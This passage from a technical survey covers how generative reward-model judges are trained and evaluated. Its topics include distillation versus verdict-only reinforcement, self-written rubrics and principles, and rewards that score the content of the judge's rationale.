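The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because it needs no new kind of training. An experimenter would train a judge on verdicts alone and save checkpoints along the way, including one from before training starts. The checkpoints should be close together at first, since Xiong and colleagues saw most of the change within 300 steps, but the run should be long enough to catch a late decline. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much of any trend is due to chance.

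Every checkpoint would judge the same held-out pairs, just as Jin and colleagues used the same 405 edited problems throughout their study. Half the pairs might come from mathematics or fact-checking and half from ordinary conversation, where the choice of criterion matters more. With 400 pairs in each half, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

For the truncation test, the judge would write its rationale, and the experimenter would cut it off at each tenth of its length and force a verdict at each cut. The probability of the final verdict can't show when that verdict was settled. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines 279 judgments in which the reasons came first, and the probability of the stated verdict was never below 0.99998. By then, the rationale had already named the winner, and the judge was only repeating it. The cuts should therefore include points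 before the first sentence that names a winner.

Forcing a judge to give its verdict immediately can make the verdict depend on the order of the answers. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), small judges would often have started with something other than a verdict. On 924 such pairs, the forced verdict changed with the order of the answers 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write first. Nearly all of these unstable forced verdicts went to whichever answer came first. The early 0.92 in the worked example could be such an artefact. If the judge gave A a probability of 0.92 when A came first and 0.08 when A came second, these early probabilities would reflect only a preference for first place, and averaging them would give 0.50.

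For the edited-reason test on the water notice, the experimenter would change "B gives the wrong day" to "A gives the wrong day" before the judge names a winner, then count how often the verdict switches to B. The experimenter would also run two controls, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and a change to a reason that shouldn't matter. Late in training, one of Jin and colleagues' models was right on 97% of problems after edits that left the correct answer unchanged, but on only 21% after edits that reversed it. The first result is a useful control because it shows that the edits themselves hadn't confused the model, which mostly kept its old answer. With a judge, the experimenter would also have to record whether it notices the false statement and corrects it.

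The score could fall because later checkpoints write less informative rationales or because their verdicts depend less on the rationales they write. Giving the final judge rationales written by the untrained model would distinguish between these explanations. If its verdicts still depend on those rationales, its own have become less informative; otherwise, it has stopped relying on rationales.

The last part of the design is a control judge, trained from the same starting model on the same pairs and reward, but to give its verdict immediately. DirectJudge is a precedent for this control. Switching off the reasoning in a finished judge isn't a substitute. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges are more accurate in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, but this comparison doesn't show what the same judge could have learned if it had trained without reasoning.

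Asking the control judge for a bare verdict may not be enough either. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. For the study's most accurate model, written reasoning seemed to add 2.7 points when the researchers requested a direct answer and 16.0 when they forced one. The control judge therefore needs a format that leaves it no room to write anything but the verdict, in both training and testing.

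## Do judges taught by stronger models reason better than judges trained by reinforcement?

A developer can train a judge to reproduce a stronger model's written judgments, much like the worked solutions that helped on Yu and colleagues' puzzles. Researchers call this distillation. In verdict-only reinforcement, the judge develops its own reasoning instead. Many developers use a short stage of distillation before reinforcement.

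Imitation gives the rationale a training signal of its own. If $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's judgment on input $x$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In the water notice example, the teacher's rationale points out the wrong day. A student that would praise A's tone instead has a higher loss, even if it would also have chosen A, whereas a verdict-only reward would treat the two rationales the same. But the loss measures only agreement with the teacher, whose claims may be false, and it gives a stock opening phrase as much weight as the word "Friday".

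### All three routes in RM-R1

Chen and colleagues, who built RM-R1, tried all three routes on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. Accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Imitation only | 89.0% |
| Reinforcement only | 90.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 91.4% |

The imitation stage used only about 8,700 judgments, while the later reinforcement stage used about 64,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement alone is insufficient and that imitation helps in every category, but their category scores don't support this. Adding imitation raised the easy chat score from 92.3% to 95.3%, about the same as the untrained model's, and lowered the reasoning score from 96.3% to 95.2%. The hard chat score rose by half a point, or about two pairs out of 456.

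The two training methods therefore produce similar verdicts. The reasons could still differ, and the spurious correctness rates that Lai and colleagues measured seem to show that they do. On HelpSteer3, the RM-R1 judge built on a DeepSeek-distilled model gave an inadequate rationale for 50.7% of its right verdicts, against 32.9% for the one built on Qwen's chat model. Both judges were trained by both imitation and reinforcement, however, so the gap between them is not a comparison of the two methods.

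The Qwen version first imitated judgments written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. The DeepSeek version started from a model that had already learned general reasoning by imitating some 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues gave it no demonstrations of judging before training it with verdict-only reinforcement on all of their roughly 72,000 pairs. The comparison suggests that demonstrations of judging improve a judge's stated reasons more than demonstrations of general reasoning do. RRM-32B, trained in much the same way as the DeepSeek version, fits this pattern with a rate of 59.0%.

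The difference between the two versions could also come from their prompts or starting models. The Qwen version's training prompt requires weighted criteria and quotations or summaries of both answers, while the DeepSeek version's requires little more than a verdict. A judge that habitually quotes the answers is more likely to name a fault explicitly, which is what Lai and colleagues' meta-judge checks for. The starting model also matters a good deal. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a newer model an eighth of the size with no special training as a judge, had a rate of 34.9%, almost as low as the Qwen version's.

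Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1, which was trained by reinforcement, with Llama models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning. Both started from the same base models. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 60.0% on JudgeBench, the distilled model 46.0% and their shared base model 48.6%. This shows that training a model to imitate general reasoning doesn't reliably make it a better judge. The comparison doesn't test what a judge can learn from a teacher's judgments, because the distilled models weren't trained on preference pairs.

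### A teacher whose verdicts are right by definition

The most controlled comparison comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They made OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b the "gold" judge, whose scores count as correct, and had it rate about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning students learned to produce the score alone. Reasoning students learned to reproduce the gold judge's thinking trace as well as its score, and then went through GRPO. For a predicted score $\hat{s}$ and a gold score $s$, the reward was

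$$1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

An error of three points thus carries a penalty of about 0.11, whatever reasons the judge gives. To find out what imitation contributed, the researchers also trained two reasoning judges with GRPO alone. The table shows agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples, given as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement.

| Student | GRPO alone | Imitation, then GRPO |
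|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.10 | 85.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.99 | 89.34 |

Imitation made a modest difference for the larger student and perhaps none for the smaller one, since a gap of 0.8 could easily be noise. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO, in the combined recipe, mainly fixed malformed outputs, such as those in which the judge repeated itself without stopping. The share of malformed outputs fell from 5% to 10% after imitation to under 1% after GRPO.

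The researchers call access to the gold judge's reasoning essential, mostly because the two kinds of judge had very different effects on the policies they trained, which a later section covers. They did not score the students' rationales. The distilled judge may have learned better reasons, or it may have picked up more of the gold judge's preferences from long traces than it could from scores alone. The setting also favours imitation, because the students copied the traces that had produced the labels, and human preference labels come with no such traces.

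Agreement rose with trace length. The 8B student scored 79.88 when it imitated traces written at low effort, using about 43 tokens per judgment. It scored 85.99 with medium-effort traces, using 200 tokens, and 89.34 with high-effort traces, using 982. This suggests that the extra text helped the student, though possibly only by giving it more room for computation.

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen3 models generally judged better when they reasoned. After fine-tuning, reasoning gave only a small advantage in scoring single answers, where the 14B non-reasoning judge reached 87.82 and the 8B reasoning judge 89.34. The gap hardly changed when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to compare two answers, the usual task of a generative judge. Accuracy was 79.8% without reasoning and 85.0% with it before fine-tuning, and 90.0% and 94.8% afterwards, so the trained reasoning judge made about half as many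 errors as the non-reasoning one.

They also tested whether the teacher's criteria were enough for a non-reasoning judge. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, and Qwen3-14B received it along with the answer. This raised the untrained model's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but the fine-tuned model's only from 87.82 to 89.72. Evidently, a model can learn most of what the rubrics offered from the scores. With rubrics, the non-reasoning judge matched the 8B reasoning judge on this test, but it still failed when used to train policies.

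### Learning from one's own right verdicts

A judge can also be trained on its own judgments. In the simplest method, the judge writes several judgments for each pair of answers, and the developer trains it on those with the right verdict. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) does this without human labels, using synthetic pairs built so that the better answer is known, and repeats the process with each improved judge. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. The survey warns that repeated rounds may amplify the model's initial biases.

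The filter has the same blind spot as a verdict-only reward, because it keeps any rationale that comes with the right verdict. Take the earlier invented judge with its three routes to a verdict. Filtering multiplies each share by that route's accuracy and divides by the average accuracy. If the judge reproduces the filtered set exactly and its accuracy on each route stays the same, the shares develop like this:

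| Route (accuracy) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the decisive faults (95%) | 40% | 49% | 57% | 64% |
| Guesses (50%) | 30% | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Follows a leaning about style (80%) | 30% | 31% | 31% | 29% |

Guessing fades quickly, but after three rounds the leaning about style is nearly as common as at the start.

Con-J, described in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), also learns from its wrong judgments. It samples eight judgments per pair, matches right ones with wrong ones, and trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the right judgment more probable relative to the wrong one. In one example, soldiers laying a 2,000-metre line average 350 metres a day for three days, and the user asks what they must average over the last two to finish. Answer 1 gives 700 metres, and answer 2 gives the correct figure,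 475. Con-J chose answer 2, but its rationale calls answer 1 "straightforward and accurate". A filter that checks only verdicts would keep this judgment as a good example.

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate Con-J's rationales at five stages of training. The rationales became more correct but less consistent with the judge's own verdicts. The researchers suspect that the verdicts improved faster because only the verdicts were supervised. The rise in correctness is encouraging, but better verdicts alone could have produced it, because the ratings cover right and wrong verdicts together and a rationale for the wrong answer will usually get a low rating.

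Better evidence for self-written rationales comes from an experiment with biased data. Ye and colleagues rewrote maths answers so that the correct one always had a more conversational style in part of the training set, then reversed the pattern in the test. When more than about 20% of the training pairs carried the bias, the judge that wrote rationales did clearly better than a version trained without them. The two did about equally well on unaltered test pairs. Learning to write reasons can apparently protect a judge against a surface cue, even if nobody checks the reasons.

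Online reinforcement may still make better use of the same labels. EvalPlanner learned from the same 22,000 pairs as J1, through two rounds of DPO. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the 8B version of EvalPlanner scored 30.2% on JudgeBench, while J1 scored 42.0%. At 70B the gap was smaller, with EvalPlanner at 56.6% and J1 at 60.0%, and EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench.

### Reasons, or only their style?

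A student can copy the form of a teacher's judgment without learning the ability behind it. If the teacher writes that A has 34 words and B has 90, the student learns to include two word counts when it compares responses on a word limit, but it may not learn to count the words accurately.

Ye and colleagues point out a related weakness. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can both be right, for different pairs. Because the two sentences share nearly all their words, a model trained to imitate them may learn the wording without learning when each version applies. Training Con-J only to imitate its own correct judgments raised its accuracy on creative writing from 53.6% to just 54.6%, and on mathematics by less than a point. The full method reached 72.4% on creative writing. A stronger teacher's text offers more to learn from than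 the judge's own, so this result may not fully apply to judges taught by stronger models.

RM-R1's showcase example shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists eleven without explanation, and answer B explains seven. A 14B judge trained by reinforcement alone chose relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria and preferred A for its range and tidy layout. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and preferred B because A lists atypical symptoms such as "vision loss". Chen and colleagues present this as a judgment based on content rather than surface features.

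The criterion is clearly better, but the way it is applied is doubtful. Vision problems are a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. RM-R1 also accepts B's odd claim that the disease commonly causes dark patches on the hands and feet, and doesn't mention that B omits two well-known signs, jaundice and swelling of the hands and feet. The student had learned to judge a medical answer on accuracy, but the confident paragraph it wrote about accuracy was partly wrong. One example can't show how common this is, but a reader who didn't know the disease would have found the rationale convincing.

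The *RightDiff* experiment is the best measurement so far of how imitation affects a judge's reasons. Training the judge to imitate a larger model cut spurious correctness by more than half, but subsequent verdict-only training undid much of the gain. Some of the improvement from imitation probably came from learning the references' format.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless have an argument for adding reinforcement. Suppose a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer, disagrees with sound judgment on 2% of the teacher's selected examples but on 10% of ordinary pairs. A student that uses the shortcut is penalized very little during imitation, but loses the reward on 10% of ordinary pairs during reinforcement. Such a gap is likely because developers discard the teacher's failures, which shortcuts often cause. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement to improve verdicts. But the argument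 assumes that the labels always follow sound judgment, and a judge could still reach the right verdict for one reason and state another.

### When the teacher already knows the answer

Teacher models get some verdicts wrong, and developers are reluctant to discard those pairs. In Chen and colleagues' formal description of RM-R1, the teacher explains the given label every time, but their appendix describes a more careful procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged each pair without seeing the label and got about 25% wrong, mostly on harder chat requests. For those pairs, o3 received the failed judgment and the correct answer, and wrote a corrected version. So in roughly 2,000 of the 8,700 training examples, o3 was explaining an answer it had been given, mostly for the harder chat requests, where the choice of criterion is most open to debate.

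The rationales the teacher wrote without seeing the label were filtered only by whether the verdict was right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found flawed rationales behind about a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's right verdicts on HelpSteer3. Still, sound rationales pass such a filter more often than unsound ones. A teacher that sees the label can reach the right verdict every time, whatever rationale it writes. The probabilities of a right verdict given sound and unsound reasoning, which Wen and colleagues call $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are then both 1, so the filter can no longer favour sound rationales.

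Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) take this approach furthest in *GRAM-R²*. They trained a separate "preference-proving" model on the human comments in HelpSteer3 to explain a given label, and used it to write rationales for a million labelled pairs. They then ran three rounds of self-training, each on half a million unlabelled examples. In each round the judge predicted the labels, and the proving model wrote reasons for those labels. Majority votes and a confidence threshold removed uncertain predictions, but the proving model would still write a fluent defence of any wrong label that the judge predicted with high confidence.

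To avoid boilerplate, the researchers sampled several rationales for each labelled pair and ranked them. For a rationale $z$, with input $s$ and label $l$, the score is

$$-\frac{\log p(z \mid s,l)}{\log p(z)}$$

Scores closer to zero are better. A rationale with a log-probability of −60 in context and −120 on its own scores −0.5, while a generic one with −40 and −50 scores −0.8. This sensibly favours rationales that are specific to the pair, but a specific claim can be false. "B leaves out the street names" would be specific to the water notice even if B included them.

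The method produces more accurate verdicts. The 8B version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, against 79.2% for a standard generative judge trained on the same labelled pairs but without the extra unlabelled data. Most of the gain came outside chat, with accuracy rising by 8.7 points in mathematics and 1.2 in chat. Con-J also became more accurate when its training included hints. When sampling gave only one-sided judgments, Ye and colleagues told the model which answer to favour, once correctly and once incorrectly, to obtain a contrasting pair. Accuracy on creative writing was 72.4% with these hints and 61.3% without them. Both rationales in such a pair are written to defend an assigned answer, so the most reliable difference between them is which answer they defend.

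There is a reason to expect harm to the rationales all the same. The student has to write the teacher's text without the label that the teacher saw. The closest it can come is to match the mixture

$$p(z \mid s) = \sum_{l} p(l \mid s)\,p_{\text{teacher}}(z \mid s,l)$$

One way to produce this mixture is to pick a winner and then write its defence, which is post hoc justification, but there are other ways. If the teacher's explanation always names the wrong day, the student can predict that sentence best by finding the wrong day in the answer. Knowing the label may also help a teacher find a real fault it had overlooked. The danger of post hoc justification is greatest when nothing in the two answers clearly explains the label, so the teacher has to invent a reason.

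An experiment could separate these possibilities. A teacher would judge a set of pairs without seeing the labels, then write a second rationale, with the label in view, for each pair it got right. Two students from the same base model would each train on one set of rationales, matched for length. Both sets would cover the same pairs, which avoids the flaw in Con-J's ablation, where removing the hints also removed the pairs that had needed them. The experimenter would check the students' claims against human reasons, then cut and edit their rationales to see whether the verdicts change. If the student trained on the label-informed rationales matched the other on verdicts but made more false claims, or settled on a winner before giving any evidence, then showing the teacher the labels would have harmed the student's reasoning.

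Developers also need to test the teacher separately by asking it to explain the wrong label. Told that B is the better summary of the water notice, it might praise the headings without mentioning the date. If careful readers found such defences almost as convincing as defences of the right label, the explanations would carry little information about which answer is better. For pairs that the teacher gets wrong unaided, it would be useful to compare a student given the label and an explanation with one given only the label. If the explanation improved neither the student's verdicts nor the truth of its claims, developers would do better to leave it out.

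## Does it help when the judge writes its own principles and rubrics?

Developers can also require a judge to state its criteria before it compares the answers. On the water notice, the judge might first write that a good summary gets the dates right and stays under 50 words, then check both answers against those criteria. Some papers call these criteria principles, and others call them a rubric.

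When a judge writes its own principles and rubrics, readers can see which criteria it chose, a step Hong and colleagues separate from applying them. But the choice gets no reward of its own in DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 or the newer Rubric-ARM, where reinforcement learning rewards a rubric only through the verdict that follows it.

### DeepSeek-GRM's principles

Liu and colleagues call their training method for DeepSeek-GRM "self-principled critique tuning". The judge reads the request and all the answers before it writes any principles. Its prompt already lists four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) with a scoring guide for each, so not all the criteria are its own. The judge adds weighted criteria for the specific request, then compares and scores the answers.

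In the first stage of training, the judge imitates judgments by a larger DeepSeek model. The researchers sampled three judgments per request, kept those that gave the best answer the top score, and dropped requests on which all three succeeded, because these were too easy. For some samples, they named the best answer in the prompt, and the resulting critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

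The second stage is GRPO with four rollouts per request. The reward depends only on whether the best answer gets the top score, regardless of the principles and weights that produced that score.

Accuracy with and without the principles, in per cent, was:

| Test | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| PPE-Preference | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE-Correctness | 59.8 | 58.2 |
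| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 69.0 | 67.1 |
| Average | 69.9 | 67.5 |

The gain is consistent, though mostly small. A judge that skips the principles presumably also writes less before it scores, so the gain could come from the content of the principles or from the extra working. Liu and colleagues also suggest that voting helps because each sampled judgment brings different principles. There is little support for this in their figures, where eight votes raised the average by 0.7 points with principles and by 0.5 without.

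An earlier experiment of theirs gives a better idea of how much principles affect verdicts. GPT-4o wrote principles and scores four times for each test pair, and the researchers used the correct answers to keep only the principles that had led to the right ranking. On difficult chat pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles, 75.9% with its own unfiltered ones and 77.8% with the filtered ones. Filtering couldn't help where all four attempts had failed, but if principles largely determined GPT-4o's verdicts, one would still expect a bigger gain from a filter that used the answers to the test pairs. Principles made more difference to Gemma-2-27B, a less accurate judge, whose score rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones.

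### The rubric step in RM-R1

RM-R1's prompt shows the judge both answers from the start and has it first classify the request as reasoning or ordinary chat. For a reasoning request, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For a chat request, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies the weights and then evaluates the answers.

Chen and colleagues added these instructions one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement without an imitation stage. Its average on RewardBench was 89.5% with neither instruction, 90.1% when it wrote rubrics or its own solutions, and 90.8% when it also sorted the requests. Rubrics raised the score on difficult chat by one point, or about five pairs out of 456. These gains in accuracy are small, and in Lai and colleagues' test even the finished rubric-writing judge often gave inadequate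 rationales for its correct verdicts.

### Rubric-ARM and its separate rubric writer

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, divide the work between two models, both built on Qwen3-8B. The rubric writer sees only the request. The judge sees the request, the two answers and the finished rubric. Both models first imitate synthetic examples, and then training alternates between two steps:

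1. The rubric writer stays fixed and supplies one rubric per pair. The judge produces seven rollouts and earns a reward for a right verdict, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion before giving an overall justification and a verdict.
2. The judge stays fixed. The writer produces six rubrics for the request, and the judge gives one verdict with each. A rubric earns 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

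The second step favours criteria that help the current judge agree with the labels, whether or not a person would use them. The format reward makes the judge comment on every criterion, but the comments needn't be true.

Each round trains the judge first because a rubric writer that learns from an unreliable judge receives very noisy rewards. When Xu and colleagues reversed the order, the average over ten tests fell from 74.8% to 72.4%. Without the format reward, it was 72.6%. In both cases, over 70% of the drop came from one test, the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to about 25%.

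Xu and colleagues compare judging with and without rubrics only for prompted commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% accuracy when judging directly and 71.3% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote a rubric for it. Nearly half of that gain came from precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy also rose by 16 points on staying on topic and by 8 on difficult chat. It rose by only about a point on HelpSteer3 and fell by 10 points on RewardBench's easy chat pairs.

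Rubrics therefore seem to help most when a judge might otherwise miss a requirement. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. One answer discusses only armed conflict, and the other calls thumb wars a harmless pastime. RRM-7B, a smaller version of the reasoning judge described earlier, produced confused reasoning about the question and gave no verdict. Rubric-ARM's rubric first required the answer to address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly.

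### Two rubrics for one pair

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their criteria with both answers in view, so they could choose criteria that suit the answer they already prefer. The water notice shows how easy this would be. Suppose the judge gives the two summaries the following scores out of 10, and only the weights are still open:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Accuracy-led weights | Layout-led weights |
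|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 4 | 40% | 15% |
| Word limit | 10 | 0 | 30% | 5% |
| Completeness | 6 | 9 | 20% | 40% |
| Easy to scan | 5 | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Weighted total | | | A 8.7, B 4.4 | A 6.4, B 8.2 |

Answer A wins under the rubric that gives accuracy the most weight, and B wins under the one that favors layout. With either rubric, the judge could describe the answers truthfully, acknowledge the wrong day, and add up the scores correctly, because the verdicts differ only as a result of the weights.

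Hong and colleagues found a judge making a similar choice. A user had asked for a project description in one or two sentences, and the judge strongly favored completeness as a criterion. The same model spread its probability over alternatives such as precision, focus and adherence when it could see the annotators' reason for their preference.

On the water notice, a verdict-only reward would penalise the layout-led rubric, because the label is A, but it would reward an accuracy-led rubric equally whether the rubric guided the judge or was written afterwards to defend A. On another pair, the judge might favour an answer with bullet points, write a layout-led rubric to justify it, and be rewarded again if the annotators also preferred that answer. Each rubric would look reasonable on its own, even though the judge had changed its standard to fit the answer it already favoured.

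Seeing the answers can also improve a rubric. The conflict between Thursday and Friday might lead the judge to include a date check that it could otherwise have omitted.

A judge can also write a rubric and then fail to follow it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user complains that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In answer 1, the assistant admits that it has no live data and explains how to look prices up. In answer 2, it supplies new prices. DeepSeek-GRM wrote a weighted rubric and found answer 2 better on accurate prices (30%) and updating the table (15%), and answer 1 better on guidance (20%) and clarity (15%). Both answers met the remaining criteria. The assessment favoured answer 2 on criteria worth 45% and answer 1 on criteria worth 35%, but DeepSeek-GRM scored answer 1 at 7 and answer 2 at 5.

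Answer 2 is labeled as the better one, and Liu and colleagues say the judge erred because it couldn't check live prices and perhaps because its weights were badly balanced. But the stated weights didn't produce the judge's scores unless it saw much larger differences on the criteria with less weight. The judge also credits answer 2 with accurate prices, which it couldn't check.

### Tests and safeguards

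The simplest safeguard is to write the rubric from the request alone, as Rubric-ARM does. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, generating principles in advance and storing them. A model that never sees the answers can't tailor its criteria to one of them, but it can still learn which criteria tend to produce correct verdicts across thousands of requests. If annotators often liked well-organised answers, "clear structure" would earn rewards even for requests where structure hardly matters.

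A judge can also misapply a good rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes ReVeR, a system whose judge can run short programs. On one prompt, ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote the same strict rule based on how often the letter "p" appeared. ReVeR's judge counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and in all six runs it chose the answer that satisfied the rule. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the answers and chose the wrong one every time, regardless of which came first. The paper concludes that a rubric's fidelity, the accuracy of the verdicts and the judge's usefulness for training have to be measured separately. The non-reasoning judge that did well with supplied rubrics but failed when used to train policies is an example of why.

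Another safeguard is to keep the rubric fixed across comparisons. When Xu and colleagues use Rubric-ARM to train a policy, the judge compares each pair in both orders with the same rubric. The same idea can be used to test judges that write their criteria after reading the answers. An experimenter could collect the rubrics such a judge writes for A against B, B against A, and A against a third answer. If the weight on layout rose whenever the answer with bullet points came first, the judge would be fitting its rubric to its preference for whichever answer comes first. Using one rubric for every answer to a request would prevent this.

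An experimenter can test whether the verdict depends on the rubric by swapping in a rubric from another request. This is a better control than deleting the rubric, because the judge still has a similar amount of text to work with. Hong and colleagues swapped annotators' reasons in the same way to study how they affect the model's choice of criteria. At positions where the reason made the model more certain, they compared its most likely criterion with the criteria that had decided the annotators' preference. The similarity was 0.713 with the right reason and 0.647 with one from another pair. The difference is reliable but modest, and the experiment didn't measure the effect on verdicts.

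For the water notice, the replacement rubric might come from a request for a condolence message and reward warmth and tact. If verdicts over many such swaps stayed as accurate as before, they probably didn't depend on the original rubrics. However, a capable judge might ignore the replacement because it doesn't fit the task. Supplying the layout-led rubric would be a better test, since it is at least plausible for a summary. A judge that actually follows its rubric should then switch to B.

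The weights also need to be set in advance. *PReMISE* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the judge a numbered list of criteria but tells it to use its own judgment in weighing those that matter. With the four criteria in the table above, a judge with that freedom could justify either verdict. A developer can remove that freedom by setting the weights before the judge sees the answers and having a program add up the scores. The judge could still skew the scores, but this is harder if each criterion is a narrow yes-or-no question.

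### Rubrics written by people

The best evidence on human rubrics comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers, each pair with a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks. The annotators wrote the checks from the request alone, so that the answers couldn't influence them. Two people worked on each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only what they agreed on. The checks cover both stated requirements and implied ones, such as the need for rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

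Scalar reward models and ordinary judges mostly scored between 40% and 50% on these pairs, no better than guessing. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Replacing those rubrics with the human ones raised accuracy by a further 27 points, with the same models, prompts and settings. Using more compute during judging kept helping with human rubrics, but the gains shrank quickly with self-written ones. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but poor at working out what a request implied.

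This is strong evidence that choosing the criteria was the main obstacle on these pairs. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers selected pairs that tend to mislead judges. In many of them, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has more elaborate formatting, or sounds more confident.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how closely a model's rubric matches the human one. They report the share of human criteria that the model recovers, and count any criterion without a human counterpart as a hallucination. The label is harsh, since it also covers sensible criteria that the annotators left out. A judge can also write a rubric that matches the human one perfectly and then ignore it when judging, so this measure can't replace the swap test.

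Rubrics may also reduce some familiar biases. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges that graded against a rubric gave no extra credit for long answers and showed no clear preference for their own family's writing. Judges from the 5.6 Luna family gave their own family's answers an average score of 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 judges gave 0.861 and 0.864. However, the study included only one model from each family, so it can't separate self-preference from traits specific to the two models.

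People can't write a rubric for each of the many thousands of requests in a training run. A general list of principles takes less work, but Liu and colleagues consider such lists limited in scope and inflexible, so they had the judge write its own principles. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps some human input by training a rubric writer on a small set of human critiques.

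## What happens when the content of the rationale is rewarded too?

Human critiques can help a judge choose its criteria, and they can also be part of its reward. Four training methods from 2026 score both the verdict and what the rationale says. A fifth uses no reward, and the judge instead learns token by token from the annotator's reason.

### Grading a rationale

To reward a rationale, a training program needs a way to grade it, and the simplest is to ask another language model whether the rationale is correct. Wang and colleagues, who built RM-NLHF ("reward modeling from natural language human feedback"), tried this on 49 rationales they had labelled by hand. With no human critique for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 73% of them correctly, GPT-5-mini 49% and GPT-4o-mini 27%. Random guessing would get about 50% right, so GPT-4o-mini must have erred mostly in one direction, perhaps by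 approving whatever sounded reasonable.

The same models were correct much more often (92%, 86% and 73%) when they could compare the rationale's key arguments with a human critique. Matching two texts is easier than working out which fault matters. For training, the researchers chose GPT-5-mini, which cost $2 per million tokens, compared with $15 for Gemini. GPT-5-mini was wrong on about one in seven of these few cases, so the new reward is noisy too.

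Lai and colleagues found a similar contrast in R-Align. GPT-OSS-120B, the meta-judge they used in training, gave inadequate reasons for 38% of its own correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. But when given a reference rationale, it graded other judges' rationales much as Gemini 3 Pro did (F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.91).

### Four rewards for the same four rollouts

None of the four methods gives credit for the rationale when the verdict is wrong. Let $c$ be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

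RM-NLHF adds a bonus to the verdict reward:

$$R = c\,(1+\lambda b)$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the rationale's F1 score against the human critique is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a rationale score:

$$R = c\,a, \qquad a = \frac{1}{H}\sum_k P_k\,m_k$$

$H$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. This measure, average precision, comes from search engine evaluation and is higher when the best results come first. Suppose the annotators of the water notice gave three reasons: the wrong day, the word limit and the unrequested formatting. A judge that lists the wrong day, A's friendly tone and the word limit, in that order, scores (1 + 2/3) / 3, or about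 0.56. Moving the remark about tone to the end would raise the score to 0.67.

R-Align is all or nothing:

$$R = c\,g$$

The meta-judge sets $g$ to 1 if the rationale contains the decisive reasons in the reference, and to 0 if it doesn't.

EnGRICH, the newest of the four, again uses a bonus, but Li and colleagues base it on a rubric written for the particular pair of answers:

$$R = c\,(1+\lambda q), \qquad q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

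The rubric lists one to five claims that a good rationale should make. A second model counts how many the judge's rationale covers correctly ($m$), omits ($u$) or misstates ($e$). A rationale that correctly covers two of three claims scores 0.8 if it omits the third and 0.67 if it misstates it.

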